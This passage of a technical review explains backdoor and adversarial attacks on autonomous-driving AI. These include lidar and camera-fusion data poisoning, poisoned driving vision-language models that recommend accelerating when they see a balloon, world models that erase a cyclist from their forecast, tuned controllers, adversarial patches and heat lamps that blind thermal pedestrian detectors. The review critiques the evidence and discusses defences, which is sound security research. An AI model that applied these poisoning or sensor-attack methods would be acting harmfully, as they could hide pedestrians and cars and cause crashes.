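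In the physical trial, the researchers drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a black Honda sedan, from 30 metres away to 5. The backdoored detector missed the Honda in 96% of 187 scans with a cargo bag on its roof, and in 97% of 130 scans with an exercise ball there instead. These are rates per scan for one target car, and successive scans of an approach look alike. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how an untampered detector performs with a bag on the roof, the kind of control that made BadNets convincing. They note that specially shaped roof objects can hide a car from an untampered detector, so the bag alone may account for some of the misses.

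Replacing the bag with a cardboard box or a suitcase still hid the car in 76% of scans. This flexibility makes the attack easier to carry out, but ordinary luggage could also set off the backdoor by accident, a problem the mud trigger shares.

### A painted plate in the rear window

A large bag is a conspicuous trigger, but a small object returns few lidar points. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025; published at the AAAI conference in 2026) tries to solve both problems with a flat plate of about 20 by 30 cm, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign, on a car's rear window. Glass returns few points, so the plate stands out in the lidar data.

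Its material matters because surfaces reflect in two ways. Polished metal reflects like a mirror (specular reflection) and sends a strong echo back only when the beam hits it almost head-on. A rough, pale surface scatters light in many directions (diffuse reflection), so some reaches the sensor from most angles. The researchers scored each material $M$ by

$$\lambda R_{\text{specular}}(M) + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{diffuse}}(M),$$

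with $\lambda = 0.2$ to favour diffuse reflection, at the 905-nanometre wavelength that most automotive lidars use. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, came first. They later tested real plates:

| | Specular | Diffuse | Score | Attack success with a real plate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 95.9 |
| Aluminium | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 37.3 |
| Copper | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 78.4 |
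| Paper (three versions) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 46.1–51.0 |

The score ranks the best material first but is otherwise a poor guide. It ranks aluminium second, although aluminium did worse than paper. The result also depends on $\lambda$, because aluminium would overtake titanium dioxide at any value above about 0.25.

The next step is to give the simulated plate a realistic intensity. The Oren–Nayar model, a standard description of rough surfaces, puts diffuse reflection at

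$$R = \frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A + B\,\max(0,\cos\Delta\phi)\,\sin\alpha\,\tan\beta\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the material's diffuse reflectance and $A$ and $B$ depend on its roughness. The angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the larger and smaller of the angles at which light arrives and leaves, and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two directions around the surface. Someone editing a stored scan doesn't know these angles, so Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the terms with their averages over all directions. The cosine term averages $1/\pi$ and the remaining product $4/3$, which leaves

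$$R \approx \frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A + \frac{4B}{3\pi}\right).$$

For titanium dioxide this comes to about 0.26 from any direction.

The number of points also has to fall with distance. For a plate of width $w$ and height $h$ on a car at distance $d$, the simulation draws a grid of $n_y$ by $n_z$ points:

$$n_y = \max\left(m_l, \frac{s\,w}{d}\right), \qquad n_z = \max\left(m_l, \frac{s\,h}{d}\right).$$

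The constant $s$ reflects the sensor's resolution, and $m_l$ is the minimum number of points. Doubling the distance cuts the plate's points to a quarter, but never below $m_l$. Without this scaling, the success rate at medium range dropped from 80% to 30%.

The researchers poisoned 15% of the scans in KITTI and tested the trained detectors on about 500 samples recorded outdoors with real plates. In one version of the attack, the false labels shrink the marked car's box, which could make a planner overestimate the available room. In the other, they remove the box. The headline success rate of 93.5% is for shrinking the box, averaged over three lidar detectors and one fusion model. Removing the box worked on 95.3% of cars with VoxelNet.

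The reflectance model may contribute less to the attack than its derivation suggests. On the fusion model, the success rate was 95.91% with intensity calculated from the reflectance model, 91.83% with random intensities, 81.63% with no intensity and 79.59% with a fixed value. The paper defines success in the shrinking attack as the proportion by which boxes shrink, but these figures look like shares of successful cases, because they match 47, 45, 40 and 39 out of 49. If so, the calculated intensity succeeded in only two more cases than random intensities.

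*MOBA* claims a lead of more than 41 percentage points over earlier methods. On the three lidar-only detectors it averaged 93%, compared with 45% for a 2023 attack called BadLiDet and 39% for the roof attack. However, the researchers had adapted both earlier attacks to use the small flat plate. The roof attack was designed around a bulky bag and had reached 96% with it in its own trial. The comparison shows that the older way of preparing data doesn't suit a small plate, but the roof attack with its original bag remains a threat to a developer who trains on outside data.

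### Sixteen scans with correct labels

Both attacks rely on false labels, which a second annotator could catch. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) leaves every label correct. Its imagined attacker attaches an object to cars that a data-collection vehicle will pass, and the developer's own staff label the cars correctly. The researchers use a substitute detector to shape the object's points so that they strongly suggest "car", and the network learns to rely on those points. A pedestrian or cyclist who later carries the object should register as a car.

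They added the pattern to 16 of 3,260 KITTI scans, or 0.5%, and continued training an existing PointPillars model on the modified dataset. When the pattern was present, the model reported a car in place of 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists, and it failed to detect nearly all the others.

The control makes this result less impressive, because a random ball of points, used in the same way in training and testing, turned 42% of pedestrians and cyclists into cars and made the detector miss the other 58%. The pattern adds 1,000 points to a person who may have returned only a few. That could well confuse a detector without a backdoor too, but Parsons and Li did not test this. The success criterion is also loose, because it accepts low-confidence detections of a car up to three metres from the object. Parsons and Li have not built the object and present the work as a proof of feasibility.

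### Does a second sensor protect the first?

Zhang and colleagues suggested fusion as a straightforward defence, since a camera can still see a car that the lidar model has learned to ignore. Whether this works depends on the stage at which the system combines data from its sensors. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three designs. Data-level fusion adds information from one sensor to the other's input. Feature-level fusion, the most common in current models, merges the features the network extracts from each sensor's data and detects objects from the combination. Decision-level fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and combines their results.

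*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined triggers that appear only in the camera image. Many fusion models project the lidar points onto the image, attach to each point the camera features at that spot, and discard the rest of the image. A small sticker may overlap only a few lidar points, and different ones in every frame, so only a small and changing part of the trigger survives.

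The researchers therefore placed their trigger where lidar points are densest and gave it a single solid colour, so that it looks the same wherever the points land. An attacker on the street has no access to the victim's lidar data, so they trained a separate network to predict the dense area from the camera image. With 15% of the data poisoned, they compared their method with three earlier image attacks on three fusion models. The success rates for shrinking a car's box, in per cent, were:

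| | MVX-Net | Focals Conv-F | EPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet | 39.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| UntarOD | 46.7 | 7.9 | 92.0 |
| OptimizedTrigger | 49.5 | 5.5 | 95.5 |
| BadFusion | 95.3 | 90.5 | 92.4 |

Fusion stopped the ordinary triggers on Focals Conv-F. The middling rates on MVX-Net come from damaged detectors, which a developer would have rejected because their average precision on clean data fell from 94% to between 19% and 65%. EPNet keeps the image features continuous, and two of the ordinary triggers worked on it as well as the specialised one. The protection was therefore a side effect of discarding pixels, and a model that makes better use of its camera may lose that protection.

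All these triggers were digital, measured 15 by 15 pixels, and were tested on cars that KITTI rates as easy to detect. A real sticker would look smaller from farther away, a weakness of fixed-size triggers that Qian and colleagues had identified. *BadFusion* therefore shows that a camera trigger can survive the fusion step, but it provides no evidence that one would work on the road.

*MOBA* tested the reverse case on MVX-Net, adding the plate to the lidar data and leaving the training images untouched. The boxes shrank in 95.9% of cases despite the clean camera view. This happens because training pushes the joint output $f_\theta(x', c)$ for a triggered scan $x'$ and a normal image $c$ towards the attacker's label. The image shows a complete car but the label gives a small box, so the network learns to disregard the camera whenever the plate appears.

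Making the car disappear worked less well on MVX-Net, with a success rate of 58.3% compared with 95.3% on VoxelNet, the lidar detector that MVX-Net extends. Camera data may have helped MVX-Net detect some of the cars, but the way the training data was labelled could also explain the difference. *BadFusion* reports that deleting boxes is a poor way to train a disappearance. It moved the boxes away from the car instead and reached 90% to 95% on MVX-Net, although with digital triggers.

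### When disagreement still helps

Camera and lidar detections can disagree only if the system produces them separately. With decision-level fusion, a poisoned lidar detector may miss the car while a separately trained camera detector reports it. The two detectors also need separate labels. If one supplier stages scenes with a real bag on the roof and deletes the car from the labels for both sensors, the camera detector can also learn to miss the car, because the bag is visible in the image too. Zhang and colleagues proposed a combined trigger as future work, with an object for the lidar and a coloured sticker for the camera. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated a similar attack without poisoning, by inserting matching false data into both sensors so that both reported an object that wasn't there.

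A comparison of the two sensors also has to cover the property that the attacker changed. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) describes an attack that makes a pedestrian appear farther away in the lidar results. The lidar detection still lines up with the camera's when projected onto the image, so a simple check passes. The paper proposes building a graph from each sensor's results, showing how the objects in the scene relate to one another, and comparing the two graphs. A shrunken box could also pass a simple check, because both sensors would still report a car in that direction.

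Once the system detects a conflict between sensors, it has to choose which one to rely on. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) weights each sensor by a confidence score, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends a similar approach after finding that the tested models depended heavily on the camera. Such scores help when a lens is blocked or a lidar is failing, but a painted plate doesn't degrade the scan, so a score based on signal quality would not lower the lidar's weight. Braking whenever either detector reports an obstacle would be safer when an attack hides a car, but it would also cause the kind of false alarms that led Uber to delay its braking.

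The one test on a complete vehicle used dormant malware in the lidar's own software rather than a backdoor in the perception model. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) installed it with a manufacturer's support, as described in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*. A light signal from about 30 metres away activated the malware, which deleted the lidar points of an obstacle ahead. The vehicle, a military-style model running its normal driving software, drove into the obstacle even though its cameras were working. Hallyburton and Pajic consider this consistent with software that relies mainly on lidar to judge where obstacles are.

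## Backdoors in models that predict, reason and steer

When a detector misses a car, another sensor may still pick it up, or the detector may find it in the next frame. Errors in forecasts, verbal decisions and steering commands are harder to catch. The planner must use a forecast before the predicted events happen, so it can't check the forecast against sensor data. A model can describe the scene correctly and still give a wrong verbal decision, such as "accelerate". An end-to-end model may output a steering command with no description at all, so an observer sees only that the car turned.

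Success is also harder to measure. Researchers can compare a predicted bounding box with a car's true position, but to score a driving decision, they must establish what the autonomous vehicle should have done. Many studies use an open-loop test, which feeds the model recorded data that stays the same whatever the model outputs. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's reactions change what it senses next, so a small error can grow or correct itself over the following seconds.

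### A red balloon and the command to accelerate

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Some experimental driving systems use such a model to make high-level decisions, such as whether to slow down, and a conventional planner to turn those decisions into control signals. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced BadVLMDriver in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. They describe it as the first backdoor in such a model that everyday objects can activate. They assume an attacker who controls the model's training and supplies the finished model, like the dishonest trainer in BadNets.

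The attacker needs training answers that recommend the wrong action but still fit the picture. An image-editing model adds a balloon to a street photograph, and the untampered vision-language model generates a response, such as slowing down because of the balloon. A separate language model then rewrites only the action, so that the answer recommends accelerating suddenly. Each poisoned example also has a "replay", which pairs the unedited photograph with the untampered model's answer to it. The replays serve as the clean part of the usual two-part loss, and the attacker sets the weight of each part.

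The attack needed both the rewriting and the replays to keep the model from recommending the attacker's action on ordinary images. When the researchers used one fixed sentence instead of rewritten answers, the model recommended that action on 35% to 83% of ordinary images. Without replays, it did so on at least 96%. With both, it did so on about 1% or less in the same tests.

Ni and colleagues attacked two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, using 3,000 images from nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving. The triggers were a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant, and the target behavior was sudden braking or sudden acceleration. On separate test images with the trigger edited in, the attack's success rate ranged from 58% to 90% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 79% for MiniGPT-4.

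In the best-known result, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 real photographs of people with balloons, some taken by the researchers and some found online. The version trained to brake recommended braking for 70%. The rates were 92% for both actions with footballs and 65% to 70% with cones, but on only 25 photographs each. All rates are per photograph and were scored on the text of the answer. The experiment did not use a simulator or a vehicle.

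A car might not follow such an answer. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), researchers replaced the written reasoning of ORION, a model that produces both reasoning and a planned path. Text calling for acceleration lengthened the planned paths in an open-loop test, but in closed-loop simulation the car drove at 6.35 metres per second, slightly slower than its usual 6.45. A planner built to follow verbal decisions would probably respond more strongly, but it might also have its own detector, which could stop it from accelerating towards a pedestrian.

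This backdoor was easier to remove than many backdoors in camera detectors. Further training on 3,000 clean images cut the football trigger's success rate to as low as zero. Ni and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a company that relies on someone else's model, but a company that adapts a general-purpose model to its own cameras might do that much training anyway.

### Slow answers and translated questions

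An attacker can also leave the answer correct and make it late. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used a faint reflection as the trigger, like one on a windscreen. They blended a second picture $x_R$ into the front camera image:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \alpha\,(x_R \otimes k), \qquad 0.1 \le \alpha \le 0.3,$$

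where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the overlay and $k$ is a filter that makes it look like a reflection. They put a long, irrelevant passage in front of the correct answer, either the start of a funny story or a false update notice. The data came from DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes, and they poisoned 10% of the training images.

Across six reflected objects, two passages and two models, the share of triggered images that produced the passage ranged from 0% to 46%. In one example, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. Liu and colleagues infer that the extra words would cause a dangerous delay, but the harm depends on whether the car waits for the complete answer. A planner that runs continuously could keep following its previous decision, though that decision might soon be wrong. The tests used recorded images with digital reflections, so they don't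 show whether longer answers would endanger a moving car.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, used a trigger that combined graffiti on a wall with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. They tested two small question-answering models on recorded DriveLM scenes. The models produced the attacker's text for every triggered example when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and for 75% of them when 2.5% was poisoned.

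The graffiti contributed little to this. Used alone, it succeeded in 30% of cases on the smaller model and 12% on the larger, averaged over three poisoning rates. The translation alone reached 85% and 95%, and on the larger model it beat the combination. The individual success rates are all multiples of 5%, so the tests may have used as few as 20 triggered examples. A car's software normally words the question itself, so someone who paints a wall cannot change the question's language. The attack is therefore a more plausible threat to an assistant that takes questions from passengers than to a car driving past a painted wall.

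### A forecast without the rider

A video world model continues a film. Given recent camera frames, it generates the frames it expects next, and some experimental systems plan from its internal representation of that future. In the notation of Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*,

$$(H_{\text{fut}}, \hat{X}_{\text{fut}}) = F(X_{\text{ctx}}), \qquad \hat{A} = G(H_{\text{fut}}, c).$$

The world model $F$ turns the recent frames $X_{\text{ctx}}$ into forecast frames $\hat{X}_{\text{fut}}$ and a representation $H_{\text{fut}}$. The action module $G$ combines this representation with a route command $c$ to produce waypoints $\hat{A}$, the points the car should drive through. Since $G$ gets its information about the road from $H_{\text{fut}}$, a false forecast can make it produce the wrong waypoints even if its own training was clean.

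Shuai and colleagues edited an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into four consecutive frames and left the next four unaltered, with no rider. The network learns to predict that this rider will vanish. The attacker doesn't have to forge a label, because the target is genuine footage. A reviewer would have to notice that the rider disappears between two frames to spot the tampering.

They fine-tuned an open-source world model, VaViM, on nuScenes clips, with 2.5% or 5% of them poisoned. They then froze it and trained its companion action module, VaVAM, on clean driving paths. The results for clips with the rider in all four input frames, in per cent, were:

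| | Rider missing from the whole forecast | Plan continues when it should yield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 18.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |

On ordinary clips, the poisoned versions scored slightly better than the clean one, so a routine quality check would not have raised suspicion.

It is unclear how well the measure in the middle column separates reckless plans from cautious ones, although the gap between clean and poisoned versions is large. One of the paper's definitions counts a plan as unsafe if the car should yield but the plan ends at least one unit ahead, presumably a metre. Even a car braking hard from city speed would travel farther than that, and the safe response in the paper's own illustration, a swerve to the left, also carries the car forward. An appendix lists only 14 and 28 triggered validation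 clips for the two poisoned versions, so the percentages may rest on a small sample.

The backdoor also affected people who did not match the trigger. The 5% version both erased the rider and planned to drive on in 24.6% of cases with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. The clean version did this for 12.5% of yellow riders. Such a model could endanger ordinary cyclists, but a tester who tried many cyclists might discover the problem without knowing the trigger.

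Shuai and colleagues limit their conclusions to one open-source system, front-camera clips and one trigger, and make no claim about other designs, multiple sensors or closed-loop planners. All the evidence comes from recorded clips with an edited rider, whereas in a moving car the model would make a new forecast with each frame as the rider came closer. Having the rider in every input frame seems to matter, because the success rate for the whole chain fell from 86.2% to 64.8% when the test also included clips with the rider in only some frames.

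### Other cars as the trigger

A backdoor's trigger can also be the way another car drives. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues built a backdoor that made a prediction module misjudge where another car was heading after that car drove in a particular way. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to models that output steering and throttle directly, in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. These models learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded drives with a reward for each action.

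One of their triggers is two cars passing the victim at the same time, one on each side. To generate many natural-looking examples, the researchers wrote the pattern as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about when things happen:

$$\Phi = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{2} \mathbf{F}_{[t_i^s,\,t_i^e]}\; \mu_i.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is true while car $i$ is inside a chosen region, $\mathbf{F}$ requires this to happen at some point between $t_i^s$ and $t_i^e$, and $\bigwedge$ requires it for both cars. Software scores each simulated drive against the formula. If the score is not positive, it changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again. In successful drives, the attacker replaces the victim's recorded action with a sudden left turn or sudden braking and gives it a high reward.

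Drives that clearly do not match the pattern serve as counterexamples and keep their correct actions. Without them, the model also reacted to similar traffic, such as a single passing car, and failed in 78% to 100% of those drives. Adding as many counterexamples as poisoned drives cut the failure rate to 13% or less on the medium and hard routes.

Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and ran 100 drives for each condition in MetaDrive, a closed-loop simulator. The share of drives in which the car failed to reach its destination, in per cent, was:

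| | Easy route | Medium route | Hard route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 0 | 23 | 18 |
| Two cars pass together | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One car passes, the other overtakes | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| One car brakes ahead, the other overtakes | 90 | 73 | 56 |

The target action was the left turn. These figures count whole drives, so they indicate harm better than per-frame rates do. However, MetaDrive gave the model ready-made measurements of surrounding traffic instead of camera images or raw lidar data. The experiment shows that a driving policy can contain this backdoor, but it did not test whether a real perception system would capture the pattern clearly enough to activate it.

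The table also has no results for a clean model facing the same manoeuvres. This control matters because clean driving models can also fail in difficult traffic. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) placed a stationary vehicle in the path of a clean reasoning model in closed-loop simulation, and the model's rate of front collisions rose from about one in four runs to four in five. In Chen and colleagues' study, the counterexamples partly make up for the missing control, since the backdoored model handled similar traffic fairly well, but a car braking sharply ahead is a hazard even without a backdoor.

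In recorded US traffic from 2005 and 2006, the two-car pattern made up 0.13% of passing events. One driver would rarely see it, but a large fleet would encounter it regularly and might expose the backdoor by accident. The attacker also needs unusual access to recorded steering commands or rewards. Chen and colleagues imagine a malicious annotation firm, but a firm that only draws boxes around cars has no reason to handle that data.

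Smoothing out abrupt actions in the training data reduced failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor's target was sudden braking, but it didn't prevent the failures caused by the left turn. Another possible safeguard is an emergency brake that is independent of the driving model. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports a closed-loop test of one, without any backdoor. Of 35 scenes in which the driving model had caused a collision, it still caused one in 9 with the brake, and in another 11 a different vehicle hit the car from behind. Such a brake might stop a car whose forecast had left out a rider, but it would do nothing against a backdoor that makes the car brake for no reason.

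An attacker who can position a car near the victim may not need a backdoor. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, mounted a screen on the back of a lead car and changed its pattern as the victim reacted. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, this led end-to-end models that had not been tampered with to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. However, the screen is more conspicuous than two cars passing at once, which look like normal traffic.

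### A controller tuned to overreact

Even with correct perception and a sensible plan, a car can crash if its controller responds badly. The controller continually compares the measured distance or lane position with the planned value and adjusts throttle, brakes or steering. A common type, the PID controller, computes its command $u_k$ at step $k$ from the error $e_k$:

$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i T_s + K_d \frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}.$$

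The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, and $T_s$ is the time between steps. Engineers can choose the gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ from recorded drives, which an attacker can poison. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes the first backdoor in such controllers. It also describes an attack on the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which chooses commands that minimise a combined measure of error and effort.

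The trigger is a rhythm. A controlled car amplifies some disturbances more than others, much as a swing responds to pushes at the right intervals. The strongest amplification at any frequency $\omega$ is the H-infinity norm,

$$\lVert G_\kappa\rVert_\infty = \sup_{\omega}\,\sigma_{\max}\big(G_\kappa(e^{j\omega})\big),$$

where $G_\kappa$ describes how the car with controller $\kappa$ responds to a disturbance and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest amplification at that frequency. Burbano and colleagues searched for small changes to the tuning data that make this value as large as possible. They changed only part of the data, limited the size of each change and rejected any result that made the car unstable, since engineers would discard such a controller at once.

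In the cruise-control scenario, the attacker drives in front, followed by an innocent car and then the victim. The attacker slows down and speeds up in a regular cycle. The innocent car does the same, and the victim's controller amplifies the changes in speed until the victim hits the innocent car. In one example, a full cycle took about 11 seconds, and the victim was travelling 19 km/h faster than the innocent car just before impact.

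The researchers ran 140 closed-loop simulations in CARLA. When the attacker accelerated and braked at no more than 3 m/s², the victim crashed in 33% of runs with the PID controller and 78% with LQR. When the attacker did so at 3.5 to 5 m/s², the victim crashed in every run with both controllers. Vehicles with clean controllers never crashed under the same manoeuvres. Chen and colleagues' main results lack this comparison.

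For lane keeping, the disturbance comes from patterns on the road that make the measured lane centre swing from side to side. With the backdoor, the car crossed the line by 62% of its width (about 1.3 metres) under PID control and by 43% under LQR. The clean car scored 0% because the researchers had set the disturbance so that a clean car would just touch the line. The patterns already disturb an untampered car, and the backdoor increases the effect.

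Burbano and colleagues also ran a physical test in a laboratory, using small robots rather than road vehicles, with one robot following another at 1 metre per second. The rear robot crashed in half the runs when the leader varied its speed by 0.25 metres per second, and in every run with larger changes. It never crashed with a clean controller.

A tool that searches for dangerous manoeuvres largely missed the backdoor. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash with PID and none with LQR. At each step, the tool chose the action that brought the cars closest to a collision, whereas this attack first lets the gap between them grow. An engineer could look for the weakness more directly by checking the H-infinity norm, a standard quantity in controller design that the attack works by raising.

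The researchers propose two defences. The simpler one, regularisation, penalises large values during tuning. It reduced the peak amplification of both PID controllers and of the LQR lane-keeping controller, but left the LQR cruise controller unchanged at 14.3 decibels, roughly a fivefold amplification. For LQR they therefore developed a method with a mathematical guarantee. It looks for the controller that performs best on the collected data while satisfying

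$$\lVert G_\kappa\rVert_\infty < \gamma \quad \text{for every change } \Delta \text{ with } \lVert\Delta\rVert_{\max} \le \varepsilon.$$

A program cannot check every possible change $\Delta$ to the data, because there are infinitely many. The matrix S-lemma, a result from control theory, replaces these checks with a single condition that standard software can handle. In several simulations with this defence, the attacker could not cause a crash.

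The guarantee covers only LQR controllers, and the developer has to choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing how far an attacker altered the data. It limits how much the controller amplifies disturbances in a simplified, linear model of the car, so a strong enough disturbance could still cause a collision.

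## Patterns, light and heat that fool an untampered model

The backdoors described so far require access to a model's training or a controller's tuning, but attacks on what the sensors receive do not. Some of these attacks use the model's weights to compute a pattern. Others exploit the way a camera builds its image, so the frame is already wrong when it reaches the perception model.

### Computing a patch

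Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas an attacker computing an adversarial patch keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each colour value of each pixel rose slightly. The attacker shifts each pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In a hiding attack, the loss is the detector's confidence that the object is there, so a low loss means the detector misses the object. In an appearing attack, the loss falls as the detector becomes more confident that it sees an object that isn't there.

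Like the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, a patch has to survive printing and changes of view, so the attacker minimises an average over many simulated views:

$$p^* = \arg\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; l\sim P,\; t\sim T}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(f(A(x,p,l,t))\big)\Big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}}(p) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{print}}(p).$$

Here $p$ is the patch and $p^*$ is the finished version. The background image $x$ comes from a collection $X$, the patch's position $l$ comes from a range $P$, and $t$ is a random transformation from a set $T$ of changes in size, angle, brightness and colour. The function $A$ pastes the transformed patch into the image, $f$ is the perception model, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the attack loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average.

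The last two terms depend only on the patch. The total variation, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}}$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages fine speckle. The printing term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{print}}$, grows as the colours move away from those an ordinary printer can produce. The weights $\alpha$ and $\mu$ set how much each term counts. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) minimises an average of this kind, and *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the printing term.

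Nobody can average over every possible view, so each step uses a fresh random sample of $N$ of them:

$$p \;\leftarrow\; p - \eta\,\nabla_p\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(f(A(x_i,p,l_i,t_i))\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}}(p) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{print}}(p)\right],$$

where $\nabla_p$ is the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose that brightening one pixel helps the attack at 5 metres but hurts it at 15. The two views push that pixel in opposite directions and largely cancel. Changes that help from most views add up, which favours large shapes and strong colours over fine detail.

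Averaging can't help once the patch gets too small in the image. Liu and colleagues put a 60 cm square patch in front of a parked car with a dashboard camera, and it had hardly any effect beyond 12 metres. At 13 metres it filled only about 31 by 31 pixels.

The gradient also depends on the weights, so an attacker who doesn't have them must compute the patch on another model and hope that it transfers. The same researchers tested this on driving images with patches meant to make a false object appear. A patch computed on Faster R-CNN fooled the detector YOLO v3 in 93.4% of images, but one computed on YOLO v3 fooled Faster R-CNN in only 6.1%. An attacker who didn't know the victim's model could hardly tell which case applied.

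### Hiding people from cameras

To fool an untampered detector, an attacker has to compute the pattern, whereas the T-shirt in Ma and colleagues' backdoor experiment could carry any picture. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) traces this work back to Thys and colleagues, who suppressed person detectors with a worn or carried patch. Wearable textures and "invisibility cloak" clothing followed. A texture that covers a whole garment stays in view when the wearer turns round, but the fabric folds and stretches, so the attacker has to average over more transformations.

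In digital tests by Liu and colleagues, a person was the hardest kind of object to hide from all three detectors, and a stop sign was the easiest.

Printed patterns of this kind don't work on thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects give off instead of the light they reflect. Zhu, Li and colleagues therefore used a board of small warm bulbs, positioned using the same kind of optimisation, in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021). According to the survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), the board costs about $5 and cut the average precision of a YOLO v3 pedestrian detector by 34.5% in recorded video. Average precision reflects both how many people the detector finds and how many of its detections are right, so the figure is not the share of people the board hid. Later attacks used hot and cold patches on or under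 clothing to change the wearer's thermal outline.

Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, hid people far more completely, without a computed pattern or anything on the person. They put a $20 commercial heat lamp in the thermal camera's view. Drivers can't see the heat, and nobody can feel it from more than about a metre away. According to the paper, companies including Zoox, Nuro and Waymo Via have fitted thermal cameras to their vehicles.

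The lamp exploits a step called equalisation. A thermal sensor records thousands of intensity levels, and the camera has to squeeze them into the 256 levels of an ordinary image. Many cameras use plateau equalisation. It counts how many pixels have each intensity, clips the most common ones at a set limit (the plateau) and uses the space this frees to bring out detail elsewhere. If no intensity is common enough to reach the limit, there is nothing to clip, and the conversion becomes a plain linear one:

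$$I_{\text{eq}} = \alpha\,\frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}\cdot 255.$$

In this formula, $I$ is a pixel's intensity before the conversion, $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest intensities in the image, and $\alpha$ is a constant of the camera, 0.83 for one of the models tested. A hot lamp raises $I_{\max}$, which darkens everything else. If a pedestrian is 30 units above the coldest pixel and the hottest pixel is 40 units above it, the formula gives the pedestrian a brightness of 159. If a lamp raises the hottest pixel to 400 units above the coldest, the pedestrian's brightness drops to 16, and the pedestrian almost merges into the background. In the laboratory, a lamp 2 metres from the camera reduced a pedestrian's brightness by 91%, and one 20 metres away still reduced it by 50%. The pedestrian's position in the image made no difference.

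The researchers then mounted three thermal cameras on a car and drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing next to the lamp, starting 50 metres away. They ran three detectors on the images. With the FLIR Boson camera, all three missed the pedestrian in every image. With the InfiRay T2S, two missed the pedestrian in every image and Faster R-CNN did so in 93%. With the XK-C130, which uses its own equalisation method, the detectors missed the pedestrian in between 43% and 78% of images. In a separate test, a pedestrian crossed in front of the cameras, and the detectors found the person at least 96% of the time when there was no lamp.

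The 100% result for the Boson came from the crossing test, in which the researchers had set the camera's plateau limit so high that the conversion became linear, to imitate a scene with very varied temperatures. At a limit of 2,500, which is within the usual range, 19% of the images in FLIR's driving dataset would trigger the linear conversion without the lamp, and at 3,500, 32% would. On most ordinary roads, the lamp would first have to push the camera into linear conversion.

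Using an ordinary camera alongside the thermal one gives some protection, but how much depends on how the model combines their images. The team added the lamp's effect to the thermal images of a dataset and left the colour images untouched. A model that merged the two images at the start became nearly useless at finding pedestrians, with its score falling by 0.80 from at least 0.94 out of 1. The score fell by 0.31 in a model that extracted features from each image separately.

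### Pedestrians made of heat

The same lamp can also produce people who aren't there. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so every few minutes the camera estimates an error for each pixel and subtracts it from the images that follow. If a hot object was in view before the calibration, the correction treats its heat as drift. Once the object is gone, a dark shape remains in its place until the next calibration. An attacker who covers the lamp with foil in the outline of a person creates a dark pedestrian that stays in the same part of the image as the car moves.

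The shape builds up gradually because the camera blends each new estimate into the old one:

$$I_t = \omega I_{\text{new}} + (1-\omega) I_{t-1}.$$

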